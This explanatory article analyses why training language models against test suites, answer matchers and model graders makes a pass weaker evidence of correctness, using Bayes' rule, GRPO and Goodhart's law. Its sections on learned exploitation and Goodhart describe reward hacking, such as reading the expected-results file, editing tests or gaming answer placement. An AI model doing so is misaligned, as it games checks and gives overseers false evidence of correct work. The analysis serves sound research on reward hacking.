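# Why automated checkers used as training signals lose value as evidence of correctness

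## What a pass from an automated checker shows

An automated checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects a piece of work without a person judging it. Software teams have long used checkers to decide whether to accept a change to a program. Developers of large language models, which write text and code from a prompt, now also train their models on checkers' verdicts, so that outputs which pass become more likely. This training may make a pass weaker evidence of correctness, because it favours whatever passes, and some of what passes is wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that a checker is always a stand-in for what the person setting the task wants, and that training against the stand-in widens the gap between the two. Judging that claim requires knowing how strongly a pass indicated correctness before any training took place.

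Papers often call the checker a "verifier". The model under check is the generator, or in papers on reinforcement learning the "policy".

### Kinds of checker

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A suite for a sorting function might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and accept only 1, 2, 3. Automated pipelines now build such suites in bulk. The Qwen Team starts from a merged GitHub pull request, a change accepted into a shared codebase, and separates the bug fix from the added tests. The suite counts as valid if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the repaired code. This check shows that the suite can distinguish one wrong program from one right program, but not that it would reject the other wrong programs a model might write. The check also does not guarantee that the tests match the written task. The Qwen Team found suites that required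 a typo from the original code as the expected output.

A linter, or static analyser, scans source code without running it. It looks for listed patterns, such as a variable that is used before it has a value. A clean result means that none of these patterns occurs, but the program can still compute the wrong thing.

An answer matcher extracts the final answer from a worked solution and compares it with an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that a matcher that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", even though the two are equal. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model, notes that switching from one extraction format to three sometimes raised scores on a competition mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points, with no change to the model.

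A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof, both written in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows. For example, it rejects a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even if the proof has a gap. A pass shows that the formal statement has been proved, but not that the statement expresses the problem somebody had in mind.

A model grader is a language model that judges another model's output, for example by checking whether a summary is faithful to an article. Some graders get a reference answer or a rubric, and some get only the task and the output. For web pages, the Qwen Team uses a grader that clicks through the finished page in a live browser.

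### Gate and reward

An automated checker can serve as a gate for finished work. For example, a team can set up its repository to accept a change only if the tests pass, and a pass is then evidence that the change is correct. A checker can also serve as a reward, in which case training adjusts a model to raise the score the checker gives its work.

People rely on an automated checker most when the work is too long to read. Carlini describes an extreme case from early 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He had 16 copies of Claude, Anthropic's language model, write a compiler without active human intervention. After two weeks, and at a cost of just under $20,000, they had produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the Linux kernel. Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the environment around the agents. He wanted the checker to be "nearly perfect",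 because otherwise the agents would solve the wrong problem, and when new features kept breaking old ones, he added a stricter check that blocked such changes. The compiler ended with a 99% pass rate on most compiler test suites, but it still could not build every real project. Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) make the same observation about coding agents in general, which produce more code than any developer can review, so oversight depends on the test suite. Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks. The shorter tasks average 5,100 lines of code in the reference solution and 53 tests visible to the agent. The longest average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, or roughly one test for every 840 lines. The researchers chose these numbers, so they don't measure industrial practice, but they show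 how much unread code a developer may have to accept because the tests pass.

*Tulu 3* named the other use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The older method scored outputs with a reward model, a neural network trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checker, and an output earns a fixed reward if the checker accepts it and nothing otherwise. The Tulu training set had about 30,000 prompts, consisting of school and competition mathematics problems with answer keys and instructions whose constraints a small program could verify. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used answer matching for mathematics and predefined test cases for code. It did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because DeepSeek-AI had observed reward hacking with them, in which a model gets a high reward in a way that defeats the intent behind it. During training,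 accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which partly explains why others adopted the method.

The same checker is often used for both training and evaluation. For competition mathematics, the Tulu team used the same rules to extract and match answers when rewarding the model and when evaluating it, although the problems were different.

An agent can also rerun the tests and edit its code until they pass, as Carlini's agents did. This selects for passing, as training does, but only within that one job, and it doesn't change the model.

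### One step of training

DeepSeek-AI's method goes by the name of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the current model writes a group of outputs, 16 in this case. The checker gives each a reward, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail (DeepSeek-AI added a second reward for correct formatting, which the example here leaves aside). Each reward then becomes an "advantage" by comparison with the rest of the group:

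$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing output has an advantage of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A limit applies to how much a single update can gain by shifting an output's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The process then repeats with new questions. DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 such steps on 32 questions each for its first reasoning model, which comes to more than five million checked outputs.

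The formula uses only each output's reward, so if one of the four passing outputs is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the other three. The method also gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output the same value, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so a bad step in a passing solution is reinforced as much as the good steps around it.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a passing output more weight when passes are rare, as on a hard question, whether or not the output is correct. When only 1 output in 16 passes, its advantage is +3.87, more than twice the figure for 4 in 16. When all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

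Not all RLVR uses GRPO. The Tulu team used Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm in which a second network's estimate of the expected reward replaces the group average. Both algorithms use the checker's verdict in the same way.

### Error rates and the value of a pass

A checker's false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. To measure either rate, a researcher needs a definition of "correct" and an oracle, which is a judgement of correctness more trustworthy than the checker's own. Most studies of mathematics count a right final answer as correct, but Gupta and Joshi note that if the goal is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

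Neither rate is what the person at the gate wants to know, which is how likely a passing output is to be correct. Bayes' rule supplies that. Let $\pi$ be the share of the generator's outputs that are correct, $s$ the share of correct outputs that pass and $f$ the false positive rate. Then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi) f}$$

Take a generator that is right 40% of the time and a checker that passes 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs:

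| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Wrong | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |

Of the 440 outputs that pass, 380 are correct, or 86%. (A fail is more reliable still in this example, since 540 of the 560 failing outputs are wrong.)

The 86% depends on both how good the generator was to begin with and how much evidence the pass added. With the same error rates, a pass would have meant a 51% chance of being correct if only 10% of the outputs had been correct, and a 97% chance if 80% had been. The pass's own contribution is the likelihood ratio, $s/f$, which is how many times more often correct outputs pass than wrong ones. Here it is 0.95 divided by 0.10, or 9.5. The odds that an output is correct are 2 to 3 before the check, and a pass multiplies them by 9.5, to about 6.3 to 1, or 86%. At a likelihood ratio of 1, wrong outputs pass as often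 as correct ones, so a pass carries no information, however high the pass rate is.

This ratio depends mostly on how often the checker accepts wrong outputs. If the checker stopped rejecting correct work, the ratio would rise only from 9.5 to 10, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 95. Real checkers differ widely in how many wrong outputs they accept. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based answer matcher tested on 500 competition problems rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model in the same role accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

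### Whose false positive rate?

The 10% false positive rate in the example depends on the generator as well as the checker, because it is an average over wrong outputs and different generators produce different wrong outputs. Suppose a test suite never tests an empty list. The same suite will catch nearly every mistake from a generator that writes faulty loops, but none from a generator whose only fault is writing code that crashes on empty lists.

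Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured how large this effect can be for model graders. They had each of 15 language models solve problems and grade the solutions of all the others without an answer key. They compared errors only on problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so that questions easy for the strong models would not distort the result. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak generator, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B.

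Even if the grader had accepted every correct answer, its likelihood ratio could have been at most 3.1 for the weak generator and 1.2 for the strong one. If 40% of each generator's answers were correct, a pass would raise the chance that an answer is correct to at most 68% for the weak generator and 45% for the strong one.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of errors the models make. Weak models contradict themselves in obvious ways, while a strong model that misses a case early on tends to carry the mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. When they used a separate model to count surface errors, it found fewer as the generators improved. Because a weaker model's mistakes are easier to reject, filtering can also shrink a stronger model's lead. On 181 fairly easy problems, Gemma2-27B led the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points before GPT-4o filtered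 both models' solutions, and by 2.5 points afterward.

These graders worked without reference answers, and nobody trained the generators against them. Gupta and Joshi say it is still a hypothesis that test suites and answer matchers lose as much when the generator improves. They add that nearly all published error rates come from a fixed set of outputs, whereas RLVR changes the generator at every step.

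## Why training against a checker changes what a pass means

An error rate measured on one generator's outputs may not hold for another's, and every training step replaces the generator with a slightly different one. The argument that this makes a pass weaker evidence has four premises:

1. The checker departs from intent somewhere, so some wrong outputs pass.
2. Training makes whatever passes more likely.
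3. Some of the wrong outputs that pass are within the generator's reach.
4. On some tasks, those wrong outputs are easier to reach than correct work.

If all four hold, some wrong outputs that pass the checker become more common with training, and on some tasks they account for most of the new passes. Passes don't necessarily become less reliable overall, because the same training may also produce more correct work.

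### The premises and their objections

For test suites, it is easy to show that the checker departs from intent. A program that ignores its input and prints 1, 2, 3 passes a sorting suite whose only test is the list 3, 1, 2. A larger suite would catch that program, but not one that memorises every test, because a finite suite always leaves some inputs untested. *The Verification Horizon* extends this premise to every kind of checker, arguing that people often cannot state everything they want until a counterexample exposes an omission. It also cites Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every possible program. The theorem offers limited support, because the argument depends on false positives and a checker can avoid those entirely by rejecting every program it cannot verify.

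A model can pass a strict checker with a wrong answer, since code that compiles can still compute the wrong thing and a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. Gupta and Joshi mention an earlier survey that nevertheless presents RLVR as effectively free of reward hacking, on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

Training against a checker makes whatever passes more likely, which is close to a description of the algorithm. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that under an idealised form of GRPO the probability of a pass settles above its starting value. Gupta and Joshi note that the analysis holds for any binary reward, so it covers false positives too. Random checker mistakes mostly average out over millions of verdicts, since no particular output benefits from them. But a test suite's mistakes are not random. Zhang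 (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a wrong program that passes a weak suite once will pass it every time, so it is rewarded every time.

Reach is a harder condition to meet, because training can reinforce only what the generator writes, and some false positives may never matter. Gupta and Joshi reserve the word "exploitable" for false positives whose trigger the generator can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of using some trick that passes. With 16 attempts per group, the trick will appear in about one of every 62,500 groups. DeepSeek-AI's first reasoning model trained on about 333,000 groups. If the trick works on only one question, the generator will almost certainly never use it on that question during training. A trick that works on every question will appear about five times, and it will get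 the largest advantage the formula allows whenever nothing else in its group passes.

The last premise concerns tasks where an attempt is more likely to be wrong and pass than to be correct. Take a hard task on which 1% of attempts are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass. If attempts are sampled in groups of 16, about 37% of groups contain no pass and contribute nothing to the update. Another 48% contain wrong passes but no correct one, so all the positive advantage goes to wrong work. Only 15% contain a correct pass. But such tasks may be rare, and a task that is hard at the start of training may become easier.

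### More competence or more exploitation

The most serious objection to this argument is that training on a checker's verdicts also makes generators better at their tasks. A better generator produces fewer wrong outputs for the checker to pass by mistake, so the share of passes that are correct can rise even if the checker remains just as flawed.

In one scenario of the example with 1,000 outputs, training raises the generator's competence from 40% to 70% and leaves the checker's error rates unchanged. In the other, competence rises only to 50%, and the generator also learns to make errors that the checker misses, so 60% of its wrong outputs pass instead of 10%.

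| Out of 1,000 outputs | Before training | More competence, no exploitation | Some competence, some exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 400 | 700 | 500 |
| Correct outputs that pass | 380 | 665 | 475 |
| Wrong outputs that pass | 60 | 30 | 300 |
| Pass rate | 44% | 70% | 78% |
| Share of passes that are correct | 86% | 96% | 61% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1.6 |

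These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume that the checker still passes 95% of correct work. A rising pass rate is therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart. Here the worse outcome has the higher pass rate. The pass rates could also be identical. If competence rose to 50% and the checker passed 44% of wrong outputs, the pass rate would be 70%, as in the scenario without exploitation, but only 68% of passes would be correct instead of 96%.

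By Bayes' rule, training makes passes less reliable only if it cuts the likelihood ratio by a larger factor than it raises the odds of correct work. If training raises the share of correct work from 40% to 50%, those odds rise by a factor of 1.5, so the false positive rate could go from 10% to 15% before passes became less reliable. If the share rises from 40% to 70%, the odds rise by a factor of 3.5, and the false positive rate could reach 35%.

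People who disagree about the argument may have different quantities in mind. Suppose training raises competence to 70% but also doubles the false positive rate to 20%. Then 92% of passes are correct, up from 86%, but the likelihood ratio has halved to 4.75. The objection from competence therefore shows that passing work can become more reliable, but a pass is still weaker evidence of correctness than it was before training.

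### Selection

Training can increase the number of wrong outputs that pass in two ways. Selection makes errors that the generator already made and the checker missed more frequent. In learned exploitation, the generator learns a way to pass without doing the task and uses it on new tasks.

The mathematics of training with a penalty on drift shows what selection does. Let $a(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to output $y$ before training, and $q(y)$ the probability after training. Training tries to maximise

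$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a)$$

where $r$ is the reward, KL divergence measures how far $q$ has moved from $a$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $q$ can be any distribution at all, the maximum is at

$$p_\beta(y) = \frac{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. With this $p_\beta$, the objective becomes $\beta\,[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\beta)]$, which is largest when $q$ equals $p_\beta$.

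Now let the reward be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The formula multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}/Z$, and that of every failing output by $1/Z$. Suppose that on some task the model originally gave probability $c$ to correct outputs that pass and $w$ to wrong outputs that pass. Training multiplies both by the same factor $k$, so the correct share of passes is

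$$\frac{kc}{kc + kw} = \frac{c}{c + w}$$

which is what it was before training. Mroueh derives the same form for GRPO, if one leaves out the limit on the size of updates and assumes a model that can represent any distribution. There the factors differ from one question to another, but all passing outputs to the same question share one factor.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as the penalty gets weaker, the trained model's distribution approaches what he calls the filtered model, the original model conditioned on passing. One could sample from the filtered model without training by running the original model and discarding every output that fails. This explains why training against a checker makes it less useful as a gate. Training builds the filter into the generator, so a gate with the same checker applies the same filter again. *RL with KL penalties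 is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the general formula as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that interpretation, training has already taken into account the evidence that a later pass would supply.

On the hard task above, a pass initially raises the chance that an output is correct from 1% to 17%. At the limit of training, every output passes and 17% are correct. The share of passing outputs that are correct is the same as before, but a pass no longer raises the chance that an output is correct.

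Across several tasks, even the correct share of passes can change. Let the hard task and an easy one come up equally often. On the easy task 60% of outputs are correct and pass, and no wrong output passes. As the penalty weakens, the odds of a pass on each task grow by the factor $e^{1/\beta}$:

| Odds of passing, compared with the original model | Easy task: pass rate | Hard task: pass rate | Correct share of all passes | Correct share of all outputs | Likelihood ratio |
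|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 60% | 6% | 92% | 31% | 28 |
| 10 times higher | 94% | 39% | 76% | 50% | 3.1 |
| 100 times higher | 99% | 86% | 61% | 57% | 1.2 |
| Limit | 100% | 100% | 58% | 58% | 1 |

Pooled reliability falls from about 92% to about 58%, even though reliability on each task stays the same. Originally, 60 of every 66 passes come from the easy task, where all passes are correct. At the limit, half come from the hard task, where five in six passes are wrong. This is also a calculation, and it assumes that the two tasks stay equally common, that every correct output passes, that the formula holds exactly, and that nothing the model learns on one task affects the other.

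Pooled reliability would fall sooner under GRPO. In Mroueh's formula, each idealised round multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/(\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)})}$, where $p$ is the current pass rate (ignoring a small stabilising constant), so the factor is larger for the hard task. If one round multiplies the easy task's odds by 10, it multiplies the hard task's odds by about 116 and raises its pass rate from 6% to 88%. Pooled reliability after that round is about 60%, rather than 76%.

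Selection doesn't always lower pooled reliability. If the easy task had 50% correct passes and 10% wrong ones, and the hard task had 6% correct passes and no wrong ones, pooled reliability would rise from 85% to 92%. The fall in the first example depends on premise 4, that wrong passes are concentrated where passes are rare.

Pure selection also cannot make the generator worse at a task, as long as the checker accepts all correct work. The pass rate rises and the share of passes that are correct stays fixed, so correct outputs become more common. On the hard task, they rise from 1% to 17% of outputs. If correctness on a task falls during training, something other than selection must be causing the drop.

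Real networks may depart from the formula. Dymetman shows that without the penalty, a model that always gives the same passing output scores as well as one that keeps the original variety. A weak penalty does not reliably preserve that variety, because a real network cannot represent every distribution and may concentrate on a few passing outputs. In his example, three of five possible outputs pass, and the filtered model gives those three probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. When the penalty is weak enough, a model that passes 98% of the time and gives 88% of its probability to the third passing output scores higher on the objective than one that passes 93% of the time and stays close to the filtered proportions. If that third output were the only wrong one of the three, 10% of passes would be correct, compared with 64% in the filtered model. If it were the only correct one, 90% would be correct,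 compared with 36%. The checker's verdicts give no reason to expect one result rather than the other.

### Learned exploitation

The formula treats each question in isolation, but an actual model uses the same weights for every question, so what it learns on one affects its answers to others. Both real gains in competence and learned exploitation of the checker depend on this transfer.

Two faulty programs can pass the same sorting tests. One drops repeated numbers but passes because none of the test lists has repeats. After training, a model that already makes this mistake will make it more often, though it will also write more correct programs. The other program opens the file of expected results and copies the answer. Because this method doesn't depend on sorting, a model that learns it on one task can use it on any task where it can read the expected results, including tasks it would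 otherwise have solved.

On the easy task in the table, selection leaves passes 100% correct however long training continues, because it only multiplies wrong passes that already occur, and this task has none. Learned exploitation can introduce them. If an exploit learned on the hard task came to produce half of the easy task's passes, pooled reliability at the limit would be 33% instead of 58%.

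*The Verification Horizon* makes a related distinction between false positives that arise passively from gaps in the tests and reward hacking, in which an agent actively seeks leaked information such as the reference solution. Those categories describe what an output does, whereas selection and learned exploitation describe how training changes how often outputs occur, so an output can fall under both distinctions. If an untrained model looks up the reference solution once in a hundred attempts, selection alone will make the lookup more common, which then gives the model more chances to learn it as a general method.

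A researcher can distinguish selection from learned exploitation by sampling the model before training and testing it afterwards on tasks it never trained on. If selection is the cause, the model should already produce the same wrong outputs before training. If the model has learned to exploit the checker, it should use the same method on new tasks. Zhang's results with small code models fit selection.

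### Goodhart's law

The argument is a special case of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways this happens. It uses "goal" for what someone wants and "metric" for what that person measures.

In regressional Goodhart, choosing whatever scores high on the metric also selects for the difference between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant model the metric as the goal plus random noise. A very high score probably reflects both a good result and lucky noise, so the goal will on average be lower than the score suggests. They say this effect "cannot be avoided" with an inexact metric. It is the mildest of the four types of Goodhart effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking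 basketball players by height alone, and says Bayes' rule seems to deal with the problem. For a checker, the correction is to treat a pass as an 86% chance of being correct rather than a certainty.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to cases where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Either the metric was a simplification that worked well enough for ordinary cases, or the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built to measure. A test suite that catches the usual mistakes of human programmers may similarly miss unusual mistakes in code written by a trained model.

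Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on the metric, or on something connected with it, instead of selecting among existing cases. A teacher who changes the grades raises the metric without students learning anything, and a coding agent that edits the tests does much the same. In a milder form, a teacher drills general test-taking skills, which raises scores on two tests and weakens the correlation between them. A model can also learn to put its answer where the answer matcher checks, which raises the pass rate without improving the mathematics.

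Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. One version is the cobra effect, named after the story that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The payment gave people a new goal that matched the metric but not its purpose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how far optimisation against a learned reward drifts from a more trusted score. The paper says its experiments probably did not capture adversarial effects, because its models were too weak for such strategies, and warns that its results might not extend to models capable of them.

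Selection is closest to the regressional variant, because it produces no new behaviour and only makes errors that already passed more frequent. Learned exploitation is extremal when the model writes kinds of output that nobody considered when building the checker, and causal when the model interferes with the check. The argument doesn't depend on the adversarial variant, because the four premises don't require a generator with aims of its own.

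### Whether reward hacking is inevitable

*The Verification Horizon* makes a stronger claim than the four premises support. It calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective" and cites *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which proves a narrower result.

Skalse and colleagues study agents in environments with finitely many states and actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a model that writes text, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Each reward function ranks policies by the total reward they can expect. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders:

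$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected totals under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising one total can never lower the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each of equal value to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom, its reward and the owner's are unhackable, because any plan that cleans more of the rewarded rooms is at least as good for the owner. If it is rewarded only for the attic, they are hackable, because cleaning just the attic gets a higher reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

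So far, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also clean a room with some probability, then under the earlier reward for attic and bedroom, cleaning the attic half the time earns more than cleaning the kitchen every time, even though the owner prefers the clean kitchen. The pair of rewards is now hackable, although neither reward has changed.

The main theorem generalises this observation. If a set of policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that it has some volume in the space of all policies, then two unhackable rewards must either rank all the policies in the set identically or include one that gives them all the same value. Both the set of all policies and the set of policies within some margin of the best meet this condition, so the theorem still applies if we consider only well-trained agents.

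For any finite set of policies, however, every true reward has another reward that ranks the policies differently, does not value them all equally, and is still unhackable. The deterministic policies, which never choose at random, form one such set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on a single line. Some infinite sets without volume also allow such a reward, while others do not. Restricting the set can also make unhackability easy to satisfy. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a pair of rewards unhackable relative to just two policies, a reference policy and the one that is best under the proxy.

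The theorem about open sets probably does not apply to language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens, and a policy can vary separately after each of them. A network with billions of weights can represent only a small subset of the space of all possible policies, and this subset has no volume in the theorem's sense. It is also finite, because computers store weights with limited precision. An unhackable reward therefore exists for this subset if the condition on visit counts holds, but nothing suggests that a given test suite is such a reward.

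We can show that a flawed checker is hackable without the theorem. Suppose one generator writes a correct program half the time and fails the checker otherwise, while another always submits a wrong program that passes. The second generator gets the higher reward from the checker, 100% to 50%, even though it is never correct. If both generators are possible, the checker's reward is hackable relative to the intended reward for correctness.

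The more important distinction is between a reward that can be hacked and one that is hacked in training. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about which policies training passes through, and they say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts a disagreement over two policies even if training would never come near either. They also report an earlier experiment in which other researchers tested hand-made flawed rewards in nine settings, and optimisation led to hacking in five. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes reward hacking as inevitable on any policy set with an open subset, but "hacking" there means that a disagreement exists, not that training leads to it.

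Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, represent each policy as a point in a solid with flat faces, positioned by how often the policy takes each action in each state. A reward is a direction in that space, and training moves the point in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises at first. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to slide along that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward. This is more likely when the angle between the rewards is larger and when training runs longer.

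To see how often optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the true reward, Karwowski and colleagues built small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states. For each environment, they drew a true reward and an unrelated one at random, then mixed the two in varying proportions to get ten proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments as optimisation of the proxy intensified, an effect they call "common (albeit not universal)". The percentage depends on the environments and the mixing, so it can't be used as an estimate for test suites, but the experiments show that an imperfect proxy does not always cause such a fall.

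They also prove that the fall can be avoided if one knows an upper limit on the angle between the rewards and stops training once the proxy gains too little for each unit of distance travelled. This rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it often stopped training while more would still have helped, and so lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed limit is wrong, and there is no standard way to measure the angle between a test suite and a person's intent.

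El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the outcome depends on the kind of error. Optimizing a proxy too far may be useless for the goal or harmful to it, depending on how often the gap between proxy and goal is extreme.

These results concern whether training makes the agent worse by the true standard, but a pass can lose its value even when the agent improves. In the table of easy and hard tasks, the generator improves at every stage, from 31% correct to 58%, while the likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 28 to 1. A rule that stops training when true performance begins to fall would never take effect there, and the team would finish with a better generator and a checker that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate.

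## Which checker errors training exploits and which it leaves alone

How much training weakens a pass as evidence of correctness depends on the kind of mistake the checker makes. A checker that accepts 10% of wrong outputs could be making any of three kinds.

The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is right or wrong. For example, a faulty test machine might pass any wrong program one time in ten, and running the same program again could give a different result.

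Systematic errors recur whenever the question or the output has a particular property. Some are of little use to the generator. Gupta and Joshi mention an answer matcher that always accepts answers off by one when the right answer is 10,000 or more. To exploit this error, a generator has to get within one of the right answer, which requires nearly all the work of solving the problem correctly.

Other systematic errors are exploitable false positives, such as when a model grader approves any answer that contains a particular phrase.

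### Random errors and Youden's J

Most of the theory concerns random errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a checker that errs at random, and find that the direction of learning depends on a single number. This is Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the notation used earlier,

$$J = s - f$$

The checker in the running example passes 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.85. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0. J is negative if the checker passes wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

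J matters because a correct output earns an average reward of $s$ and a wrong one an average of $f$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from both, which leaves the difference between them unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$. Correct outputs therefore end up with an average advantage $J/\sigma$ higher than wrong ones. Let $b$ be the share of outputs to a question that are wrong. If training is treated as a smooth process, and there is one kind of correct output and one kind of wrong output, $b$ changes at the rate

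$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so wrong outputs die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below. Noise changes only the speed, which Rad and colleagues sum up as "rate, not fate". By their estimate, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

The experiment used Python problems and Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. It treated a test suite's verdicts as correct, flipped some of them at random, and trained the model on the result for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The last column of the table below is calculated from the error rates.

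| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | unlimited |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | unlimited |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | 1.4 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 1.0 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | 0.8 |

The two checkers with a J of 0.3 show that a checker's value in training differs from its value as a gate. One never accepts wrong work, so a pass proves the work is correct, while the other accepts 70% of wrong work, so a pass is weak evidence of correctness. Training against either one improved the model, and the results were only 1.4 points apart.

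The formula predicts that the strict checker will do better at first. On a problem where 12.8% of outputs are correct, the strict checker passes about 4% of all outputs and the lenient one about 74%. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.19 for the strict checker and 0.44 for the lenient one, so training favors correct outputs about 2.3 times as strongly with the strict checker.

After 1,410 training steps, every noisy setting had lower accuracy than the clean one. Rad and colleagues say that this is too few steps to tell whether the noisy settings would eventually have caught up.

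Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance with Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. With some probability, they swapped passes and fails for every output in a group. At a probability of 20%, the average score on 90 validation problems stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean runs, and at 30% within about 2 points, but at 40% performance dropped substantially. The estimates at 20% and 30% are imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

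Inverting a group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If 20% of groups are inverted, the other 80% outweigh them, so the average update still points in the right direction but is 60% of its normal size (ignoring the limit on update size).

Lv and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, flipped the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when they flipped none.

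### Where the tolerance ends

Noise that affects single outputs seems to do more harm than noise that affects whole groups. At a noise rate of 10%, Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.89 when they inverted the rewards for whole groups and 0.86 when they inverted those for single outputs, compared with 0.90 without noise. The 0.86 comes from only two runs. An output's average reward is the same in both noisy cases, but GRPO rescales each group's rewards by their spread, so the errors cancel less completely.

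The effect of checker errors also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of rewards, even though J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts at most slower learning.

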